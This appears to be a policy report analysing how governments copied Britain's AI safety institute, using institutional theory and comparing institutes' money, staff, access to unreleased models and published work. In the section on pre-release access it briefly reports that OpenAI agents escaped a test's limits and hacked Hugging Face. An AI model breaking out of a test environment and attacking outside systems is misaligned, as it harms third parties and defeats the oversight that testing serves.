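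Decoupling can occur without fraud or incompetence. Staff who believe in an organisation's purpose often make things work "backstage", in ways the formal rules don't provide for, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. Engineers at an institute with a vague or unrealistic mandate might ignore it and run useful tests. The theory therefore gives stronger grounds for expecting a gap between structure and work than for expecting bad work. The 1977 article illustrates its propositions, mostly with examples from schools, hospitals and businesses, but doesn't test them.

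### How rewarding appearance can trap an agency

Researchers on poor countries make a stronger claim. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, use the term isomorphic mimicry for taking on the outward form of a capable organisation without its ability to perform. Their examples are reforms that changed almost everything except the result:

- A survey of schools in rural India in 1996 found 48% of teachers absent. In 2001 the government began a national programme that paid for buildings, new teachers and training. When researchers returned in 2008, enrolment was higher and many buildings were better, but their preliminary figure for absence was still 48%.
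- Mozambique adopted modern laws and software for managing public money. On a scale that donors use, it averaged a B for its formal rules and a C for putting them into practice. Officials complained that nobody had asked them what sort of system they needed.
- The Solomon Islands got a new courthouse, which cost millions of dollars. The courts used it twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew.

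Mimicry becomes a trap when agencies are rewarded for it. Pritchett and colleagues say an agency can gain legitimacy from what it achieves or from doing things the way a respected foreign agency does. If support depends on achievement, managers have reason to experiment and to let staff use their judgement. But when support depends on resemblance, following the foreign template is safer than experimenting, so staff follow rules, and follow them more closely when things go wrong.

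Suppose an institute's ten staff can either write four guidance documents a year or test one model thoroughly (the numbers are invented). A ministry that counts publications will value the guidance four times as highly as the test, while one that counts the flaws developers fixed because of the institute will give the guidance no credit. After a few years under the first ministry, the institute's staff would be good at writing guidance but would find it harder to test a model than when the institute started.

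Pritchett and colleagues estimate how slowly such states improve. They rescaled a World Bank rating of government effectiveness so that Somalia scored 1 and Singapore 10. Myanmar scored 2.5, so it could have gained at most 1.5 points in the 60 years since independence, or 0.025 a year. At that pace it would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's score. Across three such ratings, the 15 weakest countries would need an average of 672 years. These figures illustrate how slow progress has been, but they shouldn't be read as forecasts, because countries can speed up and the ratings are subjective. They also can't show that mimicry caused the slow progress, which war or poverty might explain.

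An agency can also fail because people ask too much of it too early, which Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. A new organisation that might have managed a simple task gets a complicated one, fails, and loses the supporters who would have helped it improve. The usual remedies are training, more money, a better policy or a separate project with its own systems. All of these can leave the organisation as weak as before if its managers still gain more from looking effective than from producing results.

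How much of this applies to AI safety institutes is debatable. The cases come from countries with weak administrations and involve millions of transactions by teachers, clerks and judges, whereas most institutes belong to rich states and need a few dozen specialists to do a small number of difficult jobs. Pritchett and colleagues also accept that some solutions, such as a cheap vaccine, can work unchanged in different countries. Inspect, the free British testing software, is a little like that, since it runs the same way in Seoul as in London. But deciding what to test, noticing that a model has behaved oddly and persuading a developer to take the result seriously all depend on judgement, which a government can't acquire by installing software.

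### Three ways to copy badly

Dolowitz and Marsh identify three causes of failed policy transfer that don't depend on a government's motives. Transfer is uninformed when the borrower doesn't know enough about how the policy works in its original setting. It is incomplete when the borrower leaves out something that made the original succeed, and inappropriate when the borrower ignores relevant differences between the two countries. One of their examples is Britain's Child Support Agency, which drew on American schemes for collecting maintenance from absent parents and was in serious difficulty soon after it opened in 1993.

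Governments that copied the British institute before it had produced results inevitably did so with incomplete information. Waiting helps only partly, because much of the institute's contact with developers is private. A foreign official in 2026 could read dozens of its evaluations and still not know how it gets companies to act on them.

Incomplete transfer is the most obvious risk, because few governments seem to have fully copied the British institute's flexible hiring and direct access to the head of government, which bring in people and information. But calling a copy incomplete assumes that the missing feature was essential. The British institute is a single case, and it has had money, a prime minister's attention, specialist staff and several frontier developers nearby all at once, so nobody can say with confidence which of these it could have done without.

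Transfer could be inappropriate if an institute depends on goodwill from developers who have no office in the country and little business there, or if it tests for British priorities when the government has others. India reduced this risk by changing the model's purpose, although its institute would look incomplete to anyone checking it against the British list. A government can hardly avoid both inappropriate and incomplete transfer entirely, because every local adaptation leaves out something of the original.

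### What made earlier governments adopt

The best-known study of governments copying an institution from each other concerns civil service reform in American cities. In the late nineteenth century, city politicians commonly gave public jobs to their supporters. Reformers wanted appointment by examination and protection from dismissal. Tolbert and Zucker (1983) followed the spread of these rules from 1880 to 1935. Cities adopted them quickly where the state required it. Elsewhere adoption was gradual, and cities' own characteristics predicted early adoption but not late adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities had a problem the reform could solve, while later ones adopted it because a proper city was by then expected to have it.

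The idea that late adopters merely follow fashion is less secure than its reputation. It was inferred from the finding that a city's characteristics didn't predict when it acted, but the researchers may have measured the wrong characteristics. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* reports a later analysis of 252 cities between 1900 and 1940, which covers much of the supposed period of conformity. City size, the share of foreign-born residents, the way a city elected its council and the state's own rules largely determined when and where reform happened. Anzia and Trounstine, in *Civil Service Adoption in America*, add the role of city employees, whom earlier scholars had mostly ignored. These employees stood to gain from protected jobs, so some cities may have reformed because organised workers pushed for it.

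Martha Finnemore found stronger evidence of outside influence on national science bureaucracies, the ministries and councils that direct a country's research. Only about 14 countries had one in the mid-1950s, and nearly 90 did by 1975. Countries created them with very different numbers of scientists and levels of research spending, which doesn't fit the functional explanation that they did so once they had enough of either to need coordinating. In a country with hardly any scientists, such a body had little to do. Finnemore's *International organizations as teachers of norms* (1993) attributes the spread largely to UNESCO, which taught governments that a modern state should have a science policy and a body to run it.

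Governments in Western Europe created independent regulators, agencies that ministers don't directly control, out of both need and imitation. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi 2005) follows seven sectors, including telecommunications, electricity and food safety, in each of 17 countries from about 1950 to 2002. Governments had two practical reasons to create a regulator. It reassured investors, who can't move a power station if ministers change the rules, and it made a government's policies harder for its successors to undo. Pressure from the European Union also made adoption more likely. A 1997 directive, for example, required states that kept large holdings in their telephone companies to separate ownership from regulation.

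After allowing for both, Gilardi found that governments still influenced each other's decisions, and concluded that what the regulators symbolised mattered more in this process than what they did. Polillo and Guillén (2005) found a similar mixture when they studied central bank independence in 71 countries during the 1990s. Countries more exposed to foreign trade, investment and International Monetary Fund lending were more likely to increase independence, and countries also followed others in their trading networks.

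### Whether the copies worked

These studies explain why governments created agencies, but none shows that those that did so for the sake of standing ended up with worse ones. Gilardi, for instance, recorded only whether and when a country created a regulator, so a regulator with 500 experts would count the same as one with no staff.

Studies of how civil service reform affects performance are fairly encouraging. Aneja and Xu (2023) used postal records from more than 2,300 American cities between 1875 and 1905 to compare places where the Pendleton Act, a federal law that shielded officials from political interference, took effect at different times. The law reduced delivery errors and raised productivity, and the gains were largest in election years, when it kept staff from losing their jobs. According to *Bureaucracy, Infrastructure, and Economic Growth*, cities that adopted civil service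 rules put a larger share of their spending into roads and sewers, whose benefits take years to appear.

So a reform that some cities may have adopted out of conformity seems to have worked on average. Neither study separates sincere adopters from the rest, and the post offices had no choice because the law was federal. But the post offices still improved, so an organisation can benefit from a new structure without having the right motive, if the structure changes what people do.

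A copied AI safety institute gets less from its form alone than a copied regulator does. A rule against dismissing postal workers takes effect as soon as someone enforces it, and a law making a central bank independent changes what ministers can do the next day, whatever they had hoped to gain by passing it. In both cases the legal form itself produces much of the effect. Institutes usually have no legal powers that would matter regardless of their staff, and no statute or name can make anyone able to find a flaw in a frontier model.

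Support for a link between motive and capacity therefore comes mostly from theory and from cases like the Solomon Islands courthouse. The link is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the claim that governments imitate each other.

### Agencies that grow into the role

Motives also don't divide as neatly between early and late adopters as the theory suggests. Kennedy and Fiss (2009) studied American hospitals that adopted total quality management, a method in which staff continually measure and improve their own work. They found that both groups wanted to perform better and to look up to date, whereas the standard account, taken from Tolbert and Zucker, attributed the first motive to early adopters and the second to later ones. Early adopters were more interested in gains in efficiency or reputation, while later ones were more worried about losses in either.

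A government that sets up an institute after seeing that its peers have one may fear falling behind them in both standing and testers. The German debate included both fears, so describing Germany as seeking only standing or only testers would be incomplete.

An agency's purpose can also change after it opens. A minister who wants only an announcement still has to appoint somebody, and the specialists who accept the job probably want to test models. They have reason to protect their professional reputations and, like the city employees Anzia and Trounstine describe, their jobs. Other departments may start asking them for advice. If the minister later loses interest, the institute has staff and users who will defend it. Meyer and Rowan similarly wrote that the right label can win the commitment of people inside an organisation as well as outside it.

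An agency's name also gives critics a standard for judging the government. Japan's institute began with little capacity of its own, and officials could later argue for more money by pointing out that it couldn't do what such an institute should. If it had been called a guidance office, its shortage of testers might have seemed normal.

An institute that a government set up to do real work can also become symbolic. This can happen when the ministers who wanted it leave, its best engineers move to private companies, and it keeps publishing because silence would look like failure. The government's original motives help predict how an institute behaves in its first year or two, but after that, what its funders reward probably matters more.

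### Early adopters without evidence

If Tolbert and Zucker are right, agencies created by late adopters should have less capacity than those created by early ones. AI safety institutes could show the opposite pattern, because most early adopters had no British results to study when they decided, while later ones did.

The reversal isn't complete, because the early American cities didn't need proof from elsewhere either. They had a local problem and tried a solution. Need and evidence are separate advantages. In 2023 the United States had an obvious use for an institute, since most frontier developers are American, but no evidence that one would work. By 2026 Germany had both the need and the evidence.

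The order in which governments adopted institutes is therefore a poor predictor of capacity by itself. Under the older theory, Germany's institute should be among the weakest, but if later adopters learn from earlier ones, it should have avoided some of their mistakes. Examining what each government had to work with when it started, and what it left out, would be more useful.

### Which institutes should be weak

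The theories imply that institutes should be weak in different respects. The table applies the theories to conditions visible when each institute started or when a government expanded it. It does not assess how well any institute has done since.

| Condition | Expected weakness | Most exposed | What should protect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government decided before British results existed | A design that needs major changes within a few years | United States, Japan, Canada | A host with technical staff, and a willingness to revise the plan |
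| A new name covers existing bodies, with little new money | Frontier testing, because staff continue their earlier work | Singapore, France, India | Relevant skills in the older bodies, or a separate budget |
| A dedicated body has no known special hiring rules or agreements with developers | Specialist staff and access to unreleased models | Canada, South Korea, Australia | Partnerships with better-connected institutes |
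| Ministers expect a lot very quickly | Hasty tests, or posts filled with the wrong people | Germany, and Japan as it expands | A narrow first task, and money that arrives as specialists do |
| A regulator takes on the role as well | Slow hiring, and guarded answers from companies | European Union | Legal power to demand information |

The American institute should come closest to the British one in capacity. The United States decided early to create it, but the host agency already had expertise in measurement, and the main developers were in the same country. Its greatest risk is that politicians will redirect it, which these theories barely cover. The institutes in Singapore and France should be competent at what their older bodies did well, but less reliable at frontier testing. India's institute should be the weakest at frontier testing, although that would be a failure only if it were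 the institute's aim.

Japan faces two different risks. The original institute was probably short of testers, since it planned to rely on foreign partners' evaluations. If the government now fills the expanded institute's posts mainly to match Britain's headcount, officials seconded from ministries will count as much as experienced engineers, and the institute could grow several times larger without testing many more models. This would resemble the pattern Pritchett and colleagues described in the Indian schools.

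The best protection should come from people who need an institute's findings and can tell when they are wrong. A developer that shares an unreleased model will soon notice whether the testers understand it. Other institutes can check the work through joint tests, where several teams work on the same tasks and can spot careless grading that would go unnoticed in a national report. Joint tests help only if members compare results frankly, and the courtesy that Meyer and Rowan describe could easily extend to a network of friendly governments.

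Funders can help by paying for results. Pritchett and colleagues cite a proposal, Cash on Delivery, in which a donor and a government agree on a target and the donor pays once an independent party confirms progress, without prescribing the method. Bitkom's suggestion that Germany release money only as its institute hires first-rate specialists is a modest version of this, though hiring is an input rather than a result. A finance ministry could instead ask how many serious flaws the institute had found that the developer then fixed. Even that measure could mislead, since testers might look for easy flaws, and an institute that examined a very safe model would appear to have failed.

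Money and location could produce many of the same differences even if governments had the same motives. A rich country near the developers will usually have a stronger institute than a poorer one far away. A fair test would compare governments with similar resources, such as Germany, France, Japan and Canada, and check whether those that planned the testing before the announcement now test better. Evidence against the theories would include a relabelled body with no new money that examined unreleased models as well as Britain does, or a well-funded institute that had planned its work carefully and still couldn't do it. Germany's and Australia's institutes are both less than a year old, and a shortage of staff would be normal for any new organisation.

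## What the institutes can do

According to all published figures, Britain's institute is bigger and better funded than those that followed it, and only the American one is known to have similar access to unreleased models. The rest are harder to compare because governments publish little about them.

An institute's capacity can be measured by its money, its technical staff, its access to models before release, or its published evaluations or documented influence. Each measure is more informative than the one before it, since a government can announce a budget and not spend it, or hire good people who never see an unreleased model. Governments also disclose less about each successive measure.

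### What the budgets buy

Even the British budget has to be estimated. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, gives it as $120 million a year, compared with $50 million over five years for Canada's institute and $29.9 million over four for Australia's. The article comes from an Australian news agency and doesn't specify the currencies. The British figure is probably in Australian dollars, which would make it about £60 million, close to the €75 million a year (about £65 million) that Bitkom thought Germany would need to match Britain. The Canadian figure is probably in Canadian dollars.

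Australia's A$29.9 million over four years is about A$7.5 million a year, or £3.7 million at a rough rate of A$2 to the pound. That is 6% of the British budget. The other rows in the table use rates of C$1.85, S$1.70 and ¥210 to the pound.

| Institute and source of money | Annual sum | In pounds | Share of £60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, four-year budget | A$7.5 million | £3.7 million | 6% |
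| Canada, five-year budget | C$10 million | £5.4 million | 9% |
| Singapore, grant to the host centre | S$10 million | £5.9 million | 10% |
| Japan, supplementary budget for 2024 | ¥380 million | £1.8 million | 3% |
| Japan, supplementary budget for 2025 | ¥8.8 billion | £42 million | 70% |

The British budget may soon be much larger. In July 2026 peers questioned the government about funding for AI and science after it broke up the institute's parent department (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). The extra £120 million followed in October, but *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) does not specify the period it covers. If spread over three years, the money would raise the budget to about £100 million a year and cut Australia's share to less than 4%.

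Japan's share rose from 3% to 70% between two supplementary budgets, yet its institute still had only about 30 staff in March 2026. A government can approve money much faster than it can build a staff able to test models.

The comparison also leaves out whatever a host or partner provides for free. In a hypothetical case, if an institute borrowed 20 people whose employers kept paying them £80,000 a year each, its budget would omit £1.6 million a year in staff costs, nearly as much as Japan's whole supplementary sum for 2024. Japan does rely on secondments, and has partnership agreements with five public research bodies. Singapore's figure, by contrast, overstates its institute's funding because the grant also pays for the host centre's other research.

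Britain's total also excludes the institute's priority use of the national AI computing resource. It does not count the £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab or the £70 million for a centre that will look for cyber vulnerabilities, both of which were in the Treasury's October package. A smaller country might expect its institute to do some of that work itself.

A small budget can also make tests misleading. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's warning in July 2026 that estimates of a model's cyber risk depend on how much computing the testers paid for, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A model that runs out of computing halfway through an attack looks safer than it is. The network's joint test a year earlier had found almost no benefit from a higher computing limit,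 but it used two open models, and newer ones may make better use of the extra computing. An institute with little money would probably do better to test one model thoroughly than to spread its budget over ten.

The American centre's budget is unclear. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Without such a law, an administration can reorganise the centre largely as it likes.

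### Who works there

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists about 30 full-time and part-time staff at the institute, compared with about 60 at the American centre, 60 at the EU AI Office and 200 at the British institute. A month later, Japan's Cabinet Office gave half that number for the American centre, which would make it level with Japan's institute, but the Cabinet Office's figure dated from 2024. Japan's institute was therefore probably half the size of the American one in 2026.

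Headcounts include managers and policy staff. DSIT, the former parent department of Britain's AI Security Institute, says in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff, or roughly half the total. The institute says its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In a job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, it calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team of its kind, and the available figures support that claim.

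If Britain spends £60 million on 200 people, that is £300,000 per person, including computing and grants. At that rate, Australia's average annual budget would pay for about 12 people.

### Who sees models before release

Anyone with an account can test a model that is already on sale. Access before release is more useful because the developer can still fix what the testers find. DSIT says the British institute has access agreements with the major frontier developers. The American centre has agreements with five developers.

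The EU AI Office relies on the law instead. Its powers to inspect models and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the website veda.ng. These powers should help the office get information that a company would rather not share, but they are too new to have much of a record.

Japan's memorandum with Anthropic covers evaluation methods and tools, and isn't known to include early access to models. It's also unclear whether Australia's institute has early access. Charlton says in *AI Safety Forum*, a 2026 speech in Sydney, that the institute was testing frontier models "with technical partners" in its first month. He doesn't name the models or the partners, or say whether the models were already on sale.

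British access depends on developers' goodwill, and some members of Parliament doubt that this is enough. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter dated 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asks the AI minister whether developers' voluntary commitments are still sufficient and how confident the government is in their own testing before release. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

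### What they publish and who uses it

The British institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and published a report on trends across them. Three days after Onwurah's letter, the AI minister used its findings in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). The minister told MPs that since late 2024 the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably finish had been doubling every five months, which amounts to about fivefold growth in a year. Most of the newest models, the minister said, were well ahead of that trend.

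The institute's measurements had a modest, documented influence. They helped a minister explain to Parliament how fast the risk was growing, though that doesn't show he would have acted differently without them. His statement also covered the institute's own accident with an AI agent that summer.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the British institute's accountability as adequate because its evaluation reports and free software provide more transparency than any voluntary arrangement. But the paper also describes a capability gap between the institute and the companies it evaluates. So even the best-resourced institute may struggle to keep up with developers.

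The table gives the latest figures for each body. "Planned" means a government has promised or budgeted the money, and none of the figures shows actual spending. "Unknown" means the information is unpublished or hard to find, so it isn't evidence that an institute is underfunded or inactive.

| Body | Money | Staff | Access before release | Published work or influence | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
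| United Kingdom | About £60 million a year (early 2026); £120 million more planned (October 2026) | About 200 (March 2026), over 100 of them technical (2025–26) | Agreements with major developers | Tests of more than 30 models; findings cited in Parliament | DSIT; HM Treasury; Narayan |
| United States | Unknown; bill to authorise funding (June 2026) | About 60 (March 2026) | Agreements with five developers | Model evaluations and guidance | Roll Call; NIST; MeriTalk |
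| Japan | ¥8.8 billion planned (2025 supplementary budget) | About 30 (March 2026); doubling planned | Unknown; memorandum with Anthropic (October 2025) | Guides and a free testing tool; joint tests | Japan AI Safety Institute; METI |
| European Union | Unknown | About 60 (March 2026) | Legal powers (from August 2026) | Unknown | Japan AI Safety Institute; veda.ng |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year planned for the host centre (2022–27) | Unknown | Unknown | Tests of AI agents; joint tests | IMDA; Singapore AISI |
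| Canada | C$50 million planned over five years (figure from early 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Joint tests | Dudley-Nicholson |
| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Joint tests | Seah and colleagues |
| France | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Joint tests | Seah and colleagues |
| India | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Takshashila Institution |
| Australia | A$29.9 million planned over four years, including A$3.5 million for 2025–26 | Unknown; still hiring (early 2026) | Unknown; tests with partners (2026) | Two research projects under way; joint tests before it opened | Dudley-Nicholson; Charlton |
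| Germany | Unknown | Core team (August 2026) | Unknown | None known | Pralle and colleagues |
| Kenya | No institute | No institute | No institute | Joint tests | Seah and colleagues |

### Japan's account of its own limits

Japan's institute publishes a great deal. In the year to March 2026 it produced guides to handling AI incidents, managing data quality and appointing a chief AI officer, and ran working groups with more than 30 organisations. In September 2025 it released a free tool and dataset that companies can use to check their AI systems against its guides. About ten companies then joined a task force to discuss how to improve the tool.

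The institute's long list of work includes no evaluation of a named frontier model that it carried out alone. Its organisation chart assigns 19 tasks to six teams. Eight of these tasks are mainly coordination, and only one, "technical verification", clearly involves testing.

Japan's Cabinet Office found in April 2026 that the institute could not build evaluation tools or run evaluations. That finding needs some qualification, because the institute had released its free tool seven months earlier. But the tool mainly helps businesses check their own products, which is a different job from finding out whether a new frontier model can plan a cyberattack. The institute says it will "start building" an environment for independent evaluation and later use it to study the misuse of frontier models.

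The Japan AI Safety Institute gives several reasons for its difficulties. AI specialists are scarce in Japan and abroad, and limits on civil servants' pay and conditions make them harder to recruit. The institute also has to serve ministries, engineers and foreign partners, and the people who use its work want help adopting AI as well as making it safe.

The institute's structure is another problem. It calls itself a "virtual organization", meaning that it works across several bodies, each with its own computer systems and rules on handling information. It says these separate systems and rules make it difficult to respond flexibly and promptly. If a developer shared a confidential test result, for instance, staff might have to check several sets of rules before discussing it with each other. Germany has also chosen a virtual body, so its government may face the same problem.

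An institute that wants a bigger budget has an incentive to stress what it lacks. Even so, the Japanese institute's account of its limits is fairly candid for a government body, and Meyer and Rowan would have expected an organisation built for appearances to avoid such scrutiny. The institute may have begun partly as an imitation, but its managers seem to know what it can't do and want to change that.

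### The dispute over Australia's budget

Australia's institute faced questions about its capacity almost immediately. At a Senate hearing in the first half of 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked why it had so much less funding than the British and Canadian institutes. He also asked why the government hadn't announced the appointment of Kate Conroy, who had led the air force's work on AI, to a senior post there. Pocock said the government was out of step with Australians' concerns about the effects of AI on democracy, society and jobs.

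Tim Ayres, the industry minister, replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and was recruiting more staff. He said it was only one part of the national AI plan and that its capability would "evolve over time". He also said the government was making sure it was "set up much like the UK and Canadian safety institutes", inside the relevant department.

That last point doesn't answer Pocock, who had asked about money. It defends an institute's capability by pointing to its resemblance to respected foreign ones, which is close to what Pritchett and colleagues warn about. Ayres's other points are better. The first-year figure of A$3.5 million covers only part of a year, and leaves A$26.4 million for the other three years, or A$8.8 million a year. That is still only about 7% of the British budget, before the increase.

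Charlton's speech is stronger evidence for the government's case. By then the institute had hired people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind, and had signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts to share testing methods, expertise and information about risks. It was studying what goes wrong when many AI agents interact, with the Gradient Institute, and how people can supervise very capable systems, with CSIRO and British partners. It also supports the British institute's Alignment Project, alongside a Canadian research institute, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.)

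Pocock was right about the money, but the institute can do more than its budget alone suggests. With experienced staff and British methods, it can avoid years of trial and error. It can't buy much computing, though, and will probably depend on its partners for large tests. Charlton called it "a national testing capability", but it hasn't yet published test results that would let outsiders judge whether that is true.

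### A score for 24 countries

One attempt to score countries' capacity for AI safety research appeared in November 2026. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assess how ready 24 countries are to deal with frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August. They place each country in one of five tiers on 22 indicators, one of which covers safety research and risk assessment.

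| Tier | What a country needs for safety research |
|---|---|
| S | A national research body or programme, dedicated public funding, an official method of assessing risk, and an official research report since 2024 |
| A | The body and the report, plus either the funding or the method |
| B | The body, the method or the report |
| C | Safety research by domestic institutions, or participation in international research or joint tests |
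| D | None of these |

Nearly half the countries reach one of the top two tiers. About two-thirds do so for setting standards, fewer than 40% for red teaming and tests of whole systems, and about a fifth for controls on deployment. Qiao and colleagues attribute the uneven progress in research and red teaming to the need for specialist teams, tools and sustained investment.

Countries do better on formal arrangements than on technical work, which is the pattern decoupling would produce. But countries that sincerely wanted both would probably also start with formal arrangements, because they are cheaper.

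The scores measure whether something exists, not how good it is. A research body with ten people counts the same as one with 200. Britain meets all four conditions for the top tier, and Japan appears to as well, although the Japanese institute says it still has to develop the ability to evaluate models in-house. A country that copied only the outward form of an institute could score very well.

The red-teaming indicator is stricter, because the top tier requires published results for specific models. But it counts tests by companies as well as governments, so OpenAI's work could raise the American score even if the government's centre did nothing. Qiao and colleagues don't combine the indicators into a national score and warn against treating the results as a ranking. One of the project's three leaders, Zeng, works at an AI safety institute in Beijing, and China is among the countries assessed.

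### How the predictions have done

The theories of copying implied that the American institute would come closest to the British one, and it has. They also implied that early adopters would need to redesign their institutes within a few years. Japan was planning a major expansion less than two years after founding its institute, and its shortage of testers also fits the prediction.

But the United States also acted before Britain had any results, and its institute has about twice the staff of Japan's and agreements with five developers, so deciding early can't by itself explain Japan's weakness. The United States also had an expert agency to host its institute and was home to most frontier developers, which probably mattered more.

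Australia's institute has recruited some specialists with excellent experience, which is somewhat better than expected for a new institute in a ministry with no known special pay rules. Its partnerships seem to be protecting it, as the theories suggested. The EU AI Office has reached about 60 staff despite early difficulties with hiring, though it is too soon to tell whether companies will be guarded with the office.

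Singapore's institute was predicted to be good at the work its host organisation already did and less reliable on frontier AI. Its published tests of AI agents show technical ability, but not whether it could examine an unreleased model. The predictions for Canada, South Korea, France and India are almost untestable because the necessary figures are missing.

### Other reasons for weakness

Age explains some of the differences. Germany's institute had been open for only three months at the start of December 2026, too short a time to expect many results. Age explains less in Japan's case, because its institute was two years old when it described its problems. The British institute published its first substantial evaluations after six months, though it had inherited a working team.

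Small budgets are also normal. According to veda.ng, CSIS reported in October 2024 that most institutes had around $10 million a year, while Britain's had about £50 million. At the October 2026 exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News, $10 million is about £7.5 million. Canada's budget is roughly 70% of that, and Australia's is half. Comparing every institute with Britain's, which is the exception, makes ordinary ones look like failures.

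An institute in a country with few AI developers has a harder time getting access to models and recruiting people who have built frontier models. It can still work with foreign developers, as Britain does when it tests American models and Japan did when it signed a memorandum with Anthropic. France would be a useful test because it has a leading developer, Mistral, but its institute's access to models is unknown.

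Some governments may have wanted a different kind of institute. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) explains that Japan promotes AI safety mainly through guidelines instead of binding law. An institute that writes clear guides and gets companies to follow them is useful in that system. Japan's institute had also ruled out doing its own research and development at the start, so its limited testing was partly a choice and not just a failure to do what Britain does.

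That defence is weaker now that Japan has decided it wants its own testers after all. It works better for India, whose institute should be judged mainly on its help with languages and public services.
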